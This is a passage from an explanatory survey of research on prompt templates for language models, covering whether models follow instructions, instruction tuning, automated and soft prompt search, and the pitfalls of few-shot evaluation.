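| T0, 3 billion | 32 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| T5, 11 billion | 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
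| T0, 11 billion | 16 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3, in context | 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, models learned about as much with an irrelevant template, such as a remark about zoning, as with one that described the task. ALBERT did slightly better with irrelevant templates, and no model did statistically significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones after seeing examples. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a non-significant difference does not prove equality, and they base their argument on how small the differences are.

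Most gaps between instructive and irrelevant templates are small, but not all. With 128 examples, the three-billion-parameter T5 scored 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones. GPT-3's four-point gap comes from a single run per template, so it could be noise or a real effect. A proper instruction may therefore modestly help some models.

The results for misleading templates follow no clear order. ALBERT and the smaller T5 did worse with paraphrase questions than with sports questions, while the T0 models did worse with sports questions. The differences shrank as the number of examples grew. With 128 examples, ALBERT scored 78.3% with instructive templates, 77.4% with moderately misleading ones and 78.0% with extremely misleading ones.

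### Label words mattered more than templates

Webson and Pavlick compared "yes" and "no" as label words with similar pairs such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs in which "no" stands for entailment. Given 32 examples and its best instructive template, ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the two swapped. This difference is more than twice the largest gap between template categories for ALBERT with 32 examples.

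Models learned slowly from swapped words, as one would expect if they had learned what "yes" means. But they also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", and the gap for such near-equivalents did not close until 256 examples. This fits less well with understanding, since a person would treat "agree" as another way of saying yes.

Models also did better with a misleading question and sensible label words than with a clear question and arbitrary ones. For example, the three-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" than from a clear question about entailment with "cat" and "dog". A person given the clear question would only have to learn that "cat" means yes. Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults, without verbal instructions, learned an arbitrary pairing of quantities and shapes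 to 60% accuracy within 18 trials. With many of the arbitrary label words, the models' median accuracy was still below or barely at 60% after 64 examples.

Using "cat" and "dog" as label words did little harm on SST-2, which also has two classes. This is probably because, before training, prompted RoBERTa could separate good reviews from bad ones but did no better than guessing on RTE. A model that has to learn both the task and which word stands for which answer needs more examples. Le Scao and Rush's result is consistent with this, since first names as label words did worse on RTE than a new output layer.

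### Why null prompts did badly here

Null prompts came last for every model in the table, yet Logan and colleagues found that they kept about three quarters of the gain from prompts. Most of the disagreement comes from the position of the mask. T5 and GPT-3 produced their answers after both sentences, so their null prompts put the blank last. Logan and colleagues used masked models and placed the mask between the sentences. When Webson and Pavlick did the same with ALBERT, the model learned nearly as fast after 32 examples as it did with the average instructive template. Other orders did much worse and lowered the median for null prompts.

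The deficit with null prompts also depends on the model and the number of examples. ALBERT's median deficit shrank from almost 10 points at 16 examples to 5 at 128. The three-billion-parameter T0 had a deficit of between 10 and 11 points at both 16 and 128 examples but only about 6 at 32, while the deficit for T5 with the same number of parameters grew from nearly zero to 13 points. RTE is also an unfavourable task for null prompts, since removing the template hurt RoBERTa far more there than on average in Logan and colleagues' experiments.

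Punctuation also explains part of the results. PET's entailment templates are close to null prompts with a question mark and some quotation marks. ALBERT learned poorly from a hypothesis, a mask and a premise in a row, but with PET's punctuation added it learned as fast as with instructive templates. When Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation and question marks from irrelevant templates, ALBERT and T0 did substantially worse, but removing them from instructive templates made no significant difference.

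The irrelevant templates still contain some information about the task. A quoted sentence with a question mark looks like something to confirm or deny, whatever remark comes before it. This can't be the whole explanation, because T5 did equally well on irrelevant templates with or without this punctuation.

### Instruction tuning

Few-shot training does little to teach a model to use its template as an instruction. Every example of the task has the same template, so the template never helps to tell one answer from another, and a model can learn the labels equally well from the inputs alone.

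Instruction tuning at least partly removes the shortcut of ignoring the template. Developers take datasets for many tasks, write several templates for each one, and train a single model on all of them. If some news stories come with a request for a summary and others with a question about their topic, the model must use the request or question to produce the right output. The developers then test the model, without giving it examples, on types of tasks they kept out of training.

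Sanh, Webson and colleagues trained T0 in this way in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), starting from T5 and using more than 60 datasets with hundreds of handwritten prompts. The prompts came from PromptSource, a shared collection of templates for public datasets, contributed by many volunteers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google applied the same idea to a model with 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. Some of FLAN's templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of its sentiment, which makes it harder to guess the task from the kind of text.

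A version of FLAN trained with the dataset's name in place of the instruction did worse on unseen tasks. The choice of task marker had little effect on T5, but T5 was tested on the tasks it was trained on. A marker such as "rte sentence1:" can only identify a task the model has trained on, whereas an instruction can describe a new one.

T0 suits a zero-shot test because its developers excluded all entailment datasets and prompts from its training. The next table shows averages of the per-template RTE accuracies that Webson and Pavlick published. T0++ was trained on more datasets than T0.

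| Model, no examples | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion | 65.7 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| T0, 11 billion | 75.7 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 82.4 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 |

The small T0 did almost equally well whether the template was about entailment, paraphrase or sport. With more parameters and more training tasks, the accuracy gap between instructive and irrelevant templates grew from 5 points to 25. Webson and Pavlick call the result for T0++ positive because it was the only model they tested whose accuracy differed significantly across all the template categories.

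They were still surprised by how well T0++ did with some of the wrong instructions. It scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". Experts wrote the RTE sentences, so the correct answer to the grammar question is always "yes", and a model that always answered "yes" would score only 52.7%.

However, the 78% is the best score for any of the five extremely misleading templates. With "Is this French?", T0++ scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% that a model would get by correctly answering "no" every time. Three of the five irrelevant templates also gave scores within two points of 50%. T0++ seems to have fallen back on entailment for only some templates, so the grammar question shows that a wrong instruction sometimes failed to change the model's behaviour, but not that instructions had no effect.

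### Objections and replies

Accuracy measures understanding only indirectly, and Webson and Pavlick consider several ways a model could understand its instructions and still produce these results. It might lack the competence to do the task. Someone who understands a question but cannot answer it will do equally badly however it is phrased. Before training, every model outside the T0 family scored barely above chance, and GPT-3 did better only with the exact prompt its developers had published.

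They reply that the argument rests mainly on the few-shot results, where the models reached good accuracy. This answers the objection but creates another problem, because labelled examples also show the model what the task is.

A preliminary experiment on the Winograd Schema Challenge shows that a model's poor performance on a task can hide a difference between templates. Without examples, T0 averaged 62.1% with instructive templates and 62.0% with absurd ones, such as a question about whether the pronoun married the noun. But five of the eight absurd templates gave exactly the same score, 63.5%, which suggests that T0 gave the same answer nearly every time. "No" is also the sensible answer to most of the absurd questions, so the similar averages are weak evidence about whether T0 understood the templates.

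A related objection is that these models never reason about entailment. They might rely on shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share, and the instructions might start to matter if the models could do the task properly. Webson and Pavlick answer with results they call preliminary, in which ALBERT, after training on RTE, did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset designed to expose such shortcuts.

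The results count against the idea that models could follow the template but ignore it. If models ignored it, every category should give the same accuracy, but the null prompts and at least some of the misleading ones did worse for most models. Models might instead rely on shallow cues in the examples because these are easier to use than the template. Webson and Pavlick conclude that cues alone cannot produce the differences, because within each draw all the templates came with the same examples. They think cues and templates may interact, as the punctuation results suggest, so a template's meaning could make some cues easier to use even if the model does not treat it as an instruction.

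The prediction about people was the weakest part of the argument, because Webson and Pavlick had assumed it without testing it.

### People given the same prompts

Webson, Loo and colleagues ran that test in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). They took 22 of the original templates and recruited people online, who each answered "yes" or "no" to a single test question. After excluding 93 people who answered too quickly, they compared the rest with T0++, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5, a T5 model whose instruction training included entailment tasks. For the misleading templates, they chose sentence pairs for which the literal answer was always the opposite of the entailment answer. A low entailment score therefore meant the person or model had followed the instruction.

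People did well with irrelevant templates. In 2021, Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with no examples and only a complaint about Middle English inflections as the template. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 79% with that template, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. When given two sentences and a yes-or-no choice, people seem to treat entailment as the default task. A model that does the same is behaving like a person, so the most striking result of the original study is not evidence against understanding.

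The result for misleading templates still held. When asked whether the second sentence had the same meaning as the first, people answered that question and scored 0% on entailment. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, while T0++ and GPT-4 judged entailment every time and scored 100%. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its behaviour varied a lot between templates.

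These tests used no labelled examples, unlike most of the original study. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave students 32 items in a row with the same template and, after each item, told some of them whether their answer was right for entailment. Students with an irrelevant template did almost as well as the student with a proper instruction, who made no mistakes. With the paraphrase question and no feedback, a student judged paraphrases. With feedback, the student quickly switched to entailment and noticed that the second sentence did not need to cover every detail of the first. With the grammar question and feedback, one student worked out the real task and another stayed confused.

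The pilot had only eight students in the feedback condition, but it weakens what seemed to be the strongest part of the original argument. People who receive labels can also learn the task despite a bad instruction, so a model's success with a bad template after 32 examples doesn't show that it failed to understand the template. The few-shot results also don't show that understanding produced PET's gains, because irrelevant templates, which didn't describe the task, worked about as well.

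### Current models

Small models still perform the obvious task when told to do something else, but large models now follow most such instructions. The newer tests do not repeat the original five categories. They also use models that were not trained on the task beforehand, so they resemble the zero-shot experiments more than PET.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. They measured how often a model gave the ordinary answer anyway. With $y$ as the correct answer, and $\hat{y}^{s}$ and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ as the model's answers under the standard and the unusual instruction, the failure rate is

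$$P(\hat{y}^{ns} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y)$$

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 reviews correctly under the standard instruction. If it still reports the true sentiment for 72 of those 80 when told to report the opposite, its failure rate is 90%. The rate excludes reviews the model misclassified under the standard instruction, so its ability to classify sentiment isn't confused with its ability to follow the instruction. The table gives failure rates averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

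| Parameters | Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model classified 82% of the film reviews correctly but almost never reversed its answer when asked to. The largest model usually did so. Models in between were very sensitive to the wording of the request. On financial news, the nine-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. All the models came from one family and had to answer without reasoning first. Even the smallest has more than three times as many parameters as the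 ALBERT model that PET used, which had no instruction tuning.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, found a similar effect of model size across models from three families. They told each model to answer school mathematics problems only with prime numbers. Models with 0.8, 1 and 7 billion parameters gave a prime 13% to 17% of the time, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 66% of the time.

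In their main experiment, a program searched for system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) unrelated to the task, and rejected any that contained words from the task's subject. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% with these prompts, 68.0% with prompts from PromptWizard, which optimises instructions for a particular task, and at most 60.1% with general advice such as breaking the problem into steps. The three smaller models scored about as well with irrelevant prompts as with the best alternative.

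An irrelevant prompt can therefore still work as well as a relevant one, as it did in 2021. But the question reveals the task, and the search used labelled examples to pick the best irrelevant prompts, so these results do not show how well a typical irrelevant prompt works. The prompts also transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks. The main comparison has no question-only baseline, so it does not show how much the prompts helped compared with no instruction.

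Even very large models can fail to follow unusual instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects 1,012 requests that go against habits from training, such as writing code without comments or giving a deliberately wrong answer. On the English requests for wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4 scored 90.3, but GPT-4.1 scored 30.8 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open model, scored 0. Reasoning before answering seems to help. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 58.4 when it reasoned first, while its counterpart that answered directly scored 21.9.

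Some models can detect contradictory instructions when asked to look for them, but often don't mention them otherwise. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests with conflicting instructions, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 of 87.3 and DeepSeek-R1 91.5, while most open models with fewer than seven billion parameters performed poorly. When simply given the request, even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the problem most often, mentioned it in only 45% of cases with one or two conflicts. GPT-4o responded without mentioning it in 97.5%.

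The strongest models of 2026 still favor their default behavior, though by a smaller margin. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models as coding agents under rules set by the user. All 12 did worse, by an average of 5.8 points, on rules that opposed their defaults. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, followed 85.9% of all the rules and 78.6% of those that opposed its defaults.

*MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents on longer tasks with added rules about how to behave. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent completed the task correctly but broke one of the rules. *MultiVerse* builds these tasks by adding rules to work that a reference model could already do, so the figure overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra broke the rules about when to ask for clarification only 1.1% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. Across all models, rules about what to say and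 how to format it were among those broken most often.

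## Prompts found by search and prompts that are not words

People wrote most of the templates in the experiments above, but programs can also search for them. If models work best with a natural description of the task, a search for the most accurate prompt should find something a person might have written. Researchers have searched by replacing the words of a template one at a time, by training vectors in place of words, and by having one language model write prompts for another.

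### Replacing words by gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) keeps the language model frozen and changes only the template. The template starts as the input, a row of placeholder tokens and a blank for the answer. The program then searches for better tokens to replace the placeholders.

It cannot try every combination, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $2 \times 10^{22}$ templates of five tokens. AutoPrompt narrows the choice with the gradient, which here shows how the log-probability of the correct class would change if the vector at one placeholder moved slightly. The program multiplies that gradient by the vector $e_w$ of each word in the vocabulary:

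$$\text{gain}(w) = e_w \cdot \nabla_e \ln p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the gradient is (2, −1), "film" has the vector (0.5, 0.1) and "the" has the vector (0.1, 0.4). "Film" has a gain of 0.9 and "the" a gain of −0.2, so "film" is the more promising replacement.

This ranks the whole vocabulary with about as much computation as one training pass. The ranking is only an estimate, because the method assumes a slight change to the word's vector and swapping a word is a larger change. The program therefore takes up to 100 of the top-ranked words, runs the model with each of them on another batch of labelled examples, and keeps the word that makes the correct classes most probable. After many rounds, it returns the template that did best on the development set.

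The best template AutoPrompt found for RoBERTa on film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___." The frozen model scored 91.4% on SST-2 with this template, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was ___." and 96.7% for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. Most of the gain over the handwritten prompt may come from the label words rather than the template. AutoPrompt also chooses these words and can add up the probabilities of several per class, whereas the handwritten prompt used one. Going from one label word per class to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 points, while changing the number of placeholders in the template made little difference.

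The search also improved recall of facts. On the fill-in-the-blank facts that Petroni and colleagues collected, the smaller BERT model answered 43.3% correctly with AutoPrompt's templates and 31.1% with the original ones. For the position an athlete plays, the program found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", an ungrammatical string with several sports words. Handwritten templates were still competitive where the relation was easy to put into words, as in "was born in".

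AutoPrompt needs labelled data, and these results used large training sets. With 10 to 1,000 examples, fine-tuning did better on film reviews, while AutoPrompt could do better on textual entailment, especially with RoBERTa. Shin and colleagues later corrected a bug in the first published version of that comparison. In their preliminary tests, neither handwritten nor searched prompts did much better than chance on RTE and QQP.

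### Letting T5 fill in the template

LM-BFF's search produces more readable templates because a language model, T5, proposes the words. T5 learned in pre-training to fill gaps of any length. Gao and colleagues take a training example, write its label word after it and leave a gap on each side of that word. For a positive review, T5 receives the review, a gap, "great" and another gap. If it fills the gaps with "A" and "one.", the template is "A ___ one."

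A template has to suit all the training examples, so T5 chooses each template token $t_j$ by adding up its log-probabilities over the whole training set:

$$\sum_{(x, y)} \ln P_{T5}(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1}, x, y)$$

If "A" has a probability of 0.2 for one review and 0.1 for another, while "This" has 0.5 and 0.01, their log probabilities sum to −3.9 and −5.3, so "A" ranks higher because it fits both reviews. Beam search keeps about 100 of the best partial templates at each step instead of only the top one. Gao and colleagues then fine-tune RoBERTa-large with every finished candidate and pick the one that scores best on a development set as small as the training set.

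With 16 examples per class, the searched templates scored 1.6 points higher on average than the handwritten ones across the 15 tasks. They did better on nine tasks, worse on four and the same on two. The largest gains were on RTE (73.9 against 69.1), CoLA (14.0 against 9.3) and STS-B (75.0 against 71.0). Most differences are no larger than the variation between training samples.

The top templates for film reviews were "A ___ one.", "A ___ piece." and "All in all ___." A person could have written any of these. The best template for SNLI put ", no," after the blank, so an entailment example has "Yes, no," before the second sentence.

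A search can also produce as many templates as needed for an ensemble of models. On MNLI, an ensemble using PET's four handwritten templates reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for four searched templates and 72.7% for twenty. On RTE, ensembles reached 69.2% with five handwritten templates, 73.0% with five searched ones and 73.1% with twenty.

LM-BFF's results don't establish whether natural templates are best, because T5 generates only templates to which it assigns high probability. Gao and colleagues also point out that their searches start from handwritten label words or templates, which biases them towards prompts that people might have imagined.

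### Training vectors in place of words

A language model first turns each input token into a vector. A soft prompt consists of vectors instead of tokens, and gradient descent can adjust these vectors like any other weights. Three methods from 2021 use this idea but differ in what else they train.

| Method | What training changes | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| P-tuning, on factual recall | The prompt vectors and a small network that produces them | The language model |
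| P-tuning, on SuperGLUE | The same, and the language model | Nothing |
| Prompt tuning | The prompt vectors | The language model |
| DART | Template vectors, label vectors and, it appears, the rest of the model | Nothing |

**P-tuning.** *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) begins with an example of how much a small change in wording can affect accuracy. With the template "[place] is located in which country? ___", BERT gave the correct country 31.4% of the time. Adding the word "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%.

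P-tuning replaces the template words with trained vectors. Vectors that are initialized randomly and independently tend to get stuck near their starting values, so a small network, which is not needed after training, generates them together. Some real tokens can stay in the template. On RTE, for example, a question mark after the hypothesis affected accuracy a lot.

P-tuning raised the larger BERT's factual recall from 32.3% to 50.6% while keeping the model frozen. Some of this gain may come from learning which answers are common, since the vectors are trained on many facts of the same kind. AutoPrompt guards against one form of this problem by excluding proper nouns and the training answers from its templates.

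On SuperGLUE, Liu and colleagues trained the vectors and the model together. The table gives average development scores on seven tasks after training on the full datasets.

| Model | New output layer | Handwritten prompt | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109 million parameters | 66.2 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| BERT, 335 million | 72.5 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2, 117 million | 63.0 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
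| GPT-2, 345 million | 63.1 | 74.9 | 75.6 |

Liu and colleagues use these results to argue that GPT-style models understand language better than people had assumed. For GPT-2, though, nearly all of the improvement comes from the prompt format, and replacing handwritten words with learned vectors adds less than a point.

With 32 training examples and ALBERT, the gains were larger. P-tuning scored 76.5% on RTE, compared with 62.1% for PET's average prompt and 65.7% for its best one, without PET's unlabelled text or groups of models. Another handwritten prompt in the same paper reached 70.2%, which cuts the lead to 6.3 points. On MultiRC, the lead over PET's best prompt was less than a point. Liu and colleagues also trained P-tuning for 3,500 steps, compared with 250 for PET, because its vectors take longer to learn.

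In prompt tuning, Lester and colleagues put a sequence of learned vectors in front of the input and leave all of T5 frozen. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in the largest version of T5, so a five-vector prompt has 20,480 trainable numbers, compared with 11 billion in the model. Because the model doesn't change, one copy can serve many tasks.

The prompt tuning experiments used the full SuperGLUE datasets. Prompt tuning trailed full fine-tuning with smaller versions of T5 but caught up at 11 billion parameters, where its average development score was 90.5. The largest model did well even with a single prompt vector, while most of the smaller ones needed about 20. Smaller models also did much better when the prompt vectors started as copies of the class names' vectors rather than as random numbers, but this made no difference at the largest size.

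Freezing the model helped when the test data differed from the training data. After training on questions about Wikipedia, prompt tuning scored 66.8 F1 on questions about textbooks, compared with 54.3 for full fine-tuning. Prompt tuning was slightly worse on two of the other five datasets.

**DART.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Prompt Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, learn the label words as well as the template. They take unused tokens from the model's vocabulary, assign some to the template and one to each class, and train their vectors. A second loss trains the model to recover a hidden input word with the correct label in place, much as in ADAPET. They present DART as a fine-tuning method, which implies that the model's other weights are trained too.

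DART, which learns both its template and its label vectors, gained little on simple tasks. With 16 examples per class, it scored 93.5% on SST-2, against 92.7% for Gao and colleagues' handwritten prompt, and on Subj it scored 90.7%, against 91.2% for the handwritten prompt. It gained more on SemEval, where the classes are relations between two nouns and one word seldom captures them. With eight examples per class, F1 was 26.3 with a new output layer, 43.2 with LM-BFF and 51.8 with DART. Removing the learned label vectors lowered DART's score by 4.3 points, and removing the learned template lowered it by 2.0.

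### When only the prompt may change

Logan and colleagues froze RoBERTa-large and trained only the prompt on a few examples per class. They tried AutoPrompt, learned vectors in the positions of the handwritten template's words, and a longer prompt with 20 vectors. On average, none of the three matched handwritten prompts. All three struggled to match fine-tuning with a null prompt, and on CB they trailed it by as much as 40 points. These findings conflict with the suggestion from Lester and colleagues' result that a good enough prompt makes weight updates unnecessary.

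Logan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models and settings. Lester and colleagues had found that prompt tuning becomes less competitive as models shrink, and Logan and colleagues write that their own models were smaller still. This is not strictly true, since their RoBERTa-large has about 330 million parameters and Lester's smallest T5 has under 100 million. But the explanation holds, because RoBERTa-large is far below the 11 billion parameters at which prompt tuning caught up with fine-tuning.

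The number of labels also differs, since Lester and colleagues trained on full datasets and Logan and colleagues had only 32 examples per class. Neither group varied model size and training data separately. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) lists a need for sufficient training data and slow, unstable training among prompt tuning's weaknesses. Later variants put learned vectors into every layer instead of only the input. According to the survey, one of these, P-Tuning v2, performs about as well as full fine-tuning in models from 330 million to 10 billion parameters, though it can fall behind when a smaller model has to label every word in a text.

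### Prompts that programs edit or write

Gradient methods need access to a model's weights, which companies often do not provide. Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *GrIPS*, need only the model's answers. Their program starts with an instruction that people wrote for human annotators, splits it into phrases, and makes random edits: it deletes a phrase, swaps two, paraphrases one or restores one that it deleted earlier. Each round produces five edited versions. The program scores them on 100 labelled examples and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. The score is

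$$\text{balanced accuracy} + 10H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, which favours instructions that do not push every answer into one class.

On eight two-class tasks, the search raised accuracy by 9.4 points for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 4.3 points for the smaller and 2.4 for the larger of two InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. After the search, GPT-2 scored 58.9% and the smaller InstructGPT model 60.1%, about the same as the 59.8% from always giving the most common answer. Only the larger InstructGPT model, at 66.1%, clearly did better. Deleting phrases was the most useful edit, and some of the edited instructions no longer made sense to a reader.

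One language model can also learn to write prompts for another. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for its outputs. They add a small trainable layer to a frozen, compact version of GPT-2, and this writer produces a prompt of two or five tokens. A frozen RoBERTa-large then classifies labelled examples with the prompt, and the writer's reward depends on the gap between the probability of the correct class $c$ and that of its closest rival:

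$$\text{gap} = P(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c')$$

If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and the other class 0.4, the program multiplies the gap of 0.2 by a large number because the answer is right. Rewarding only the probability of the correct class could favour prompts that make the same class likely for every input.

With 16 training and 16 validation examples per class, the five-token prompts beat handwritten prompts on every dataset in the main comparison and beat full fine-tuning on all but two. Fine-tuning did better on additional datasets, which tend to have many classes. Deng and colleagues describe the prompts as "often ungrammatical gibberish", but prompts learned for one model also worked well in others.

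More recent methods usually have a large language model write the prompts. In a typical loop, the model drafts several instructions, a program scores them on labelled examples, and the model revises the better ones. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) gives the computation needed for gradients and the difficulty of interpreting trigger words as reasons for this shift. The results can be useful in practice, as with the machine-written template for liver-scan reports and the searched questions for Jev. But a readable prompt can work well without describing the task. Batorski and colleagues' search found irrelevant system prompts that beat PromptWizard's task-specific ones on a 27-billion-parameter model.

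### Reading a learned vector as a word

A simple way to interpret a soft prompt is to find the vocabulary words closest to each of its vectors. Lester and colleagues found that the words closest to a given vector had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Class names often appeared among these words, and a prompt for BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, was close to words like "science" and "technology". But taking the closest word to each vector, in order, produced text that made little sense.

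Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be entirely misleading. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on a frozen GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and added a penalty for straying from a chosen text:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \gamma \cdot \text{distance from the text}$$

The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the nearest words reproduced the chosen text almost exactly, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with soft prompts trained without the penalty, falling from 92.4% to 91.9% on SST-2, from 88.1% to 87.3% on AG's News and from 88.0% to 86.0% on TREC. One prompt that sorted film reviews into five classes read as a line of computer code. Another that classified news stories read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two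 facts.

Prompts trained to stay close to a true description of the task reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for prompts trained to stay close to irrelevant texts.

This is possible because many vectors round to the same word. If "music" had the vector (1, 0) and "code" had (0, 1), both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) would round to "music". A deep network can turn small differences in its input into very different outputs. Consistent with this, the accuracy loss on SST-2 shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could hide a discriminatory prompt for ranking job applicants behind harmless-looking nearest words.

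GPT-2 received vectors close to those for the words of the instruction about the two facts, but training had adjusted them for classifying news. Typing the instruction itself would not have had the same effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models read ordinary text.

### Whether the best prompt is a natural one

AutoPrompt and RLPrompt are stronger evidence against a need for natural wording, since their prompts consist of real tokens. For frozen models with a few hundred million parameters, strings that no person would write can beat sensible handwritten templates, so grammar is not necessary. The meaning of the words may still matter, because some of those in the prompts are relevant to the task. "Dialogue" and "atmosphere" are words one would expect in film reviews, and "striker" and "baseman" name the kind of answer required. This resembles the earlier finding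 that keywords work at least as well as fluent sentences.

These searches also use labels to choose among a huge number of possible prompts. Like a weight update, the search transfers information from the labels into the classifier, and a strange string may work because it carries that information. The string's success therefore doesn't show that a plain description is a poor choice before any labels are used. GrIPS offers some evidence that a plain description is a good choice. Its search improved both generic instructions and descriptions of the actual task, but accuracy was higher overall when it started from the task descriptions.

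The choice between natural and learned prompts usually matters less when fine-tuning changes all the weights. On the full SuperGLUE datasets, learned vectors improved on handwritten prompts by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Gains were larger when there were few labeled examples, as with P-tuning on RTE and CB, or when the classes were harder to name than the task was to describe, as with SemEval's relations.

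## What counts as few-shot and how scores mislead

Choosing the best prompt requires labeled examples, whether a program searches for prompts or a researcher writes six templates and keeps one. When those labels come from outside the training set, papers rarely include them in the number of examples they report. Testing the fourth premise, that prompts still improve results when every label is counted, requires finding these uncounted labels.

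*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes three situations that researchers had called few-shot learning, based on the data available to the developer. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the developer has plenty of labelled data from other tasks and uses it to design a method. In tuned few-shot learning, the method trains on a few examples, but the developer uses a large held-out set from the same task to choose the prompt, the settings or when to stop training. In true few-shot learning, the developer has only the few examples, both for training and for making every decision.

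Perez and colleagues object that few-shot learning loses its advantage when it is tuned on several hundred validation examples, since one could train on those examples instead. Le Scao and Rush estimated that a prompt is worth about 280 training examples on RTE, whose development set has 277. A method that trains on 32 examples and uses the whole development set to pick its prompt has used about as many extra labels as the prompt should save.

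### Choosing a prompt from five examples

Without extra labels, a developer has to choose a prompt with the training examples themselves. Perez and colleagues tried two standard ways of doing this. Leave-one-out cross-validation hides one of the $N$ labelled examples, gives the model the others, and measures the loss on the hidden one. It repeats this for every example and averages:

$$\text{CV} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other examples})$$

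Minimum description length (MDL) is cheaper, because the model predicts each example only from those before it:

$$\text{MDL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

In both cases, the prompt with the lowest loss wins.

With only five examples, a small change in one prediction can change which prompt has the lower loss. Suppose prompt A gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Prompt B gives four of them 0.9 and the fifth 0.05, for a slightly lower average of 0.68. If B had given the fifth answer 0.04 instead, its loss would be 0.73, higher than A's, although B is right on four of the five examples in both cases.

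The main experiment used Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank facts, excluding those that are easy to guess. For each of 41 relations, Perez and colleagues had about 12 prompts and five labelled examples, which they put into the input of nine left-to-right models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. They averaged over all 120 orders of the examples.

The chosen prompts scored five to seven points below the best ones. They beat a random pick but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Neither more examples (up to 40) nor more computation consistently improved the results.

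A few dozen labels are too few to compare prompts reliably. An accuracy of 70% measured on 32 examples has a standard error of about eight points, which is larger than the difference between most of the prompts being compared. On 3,000 examples, the standard error is less than one point.

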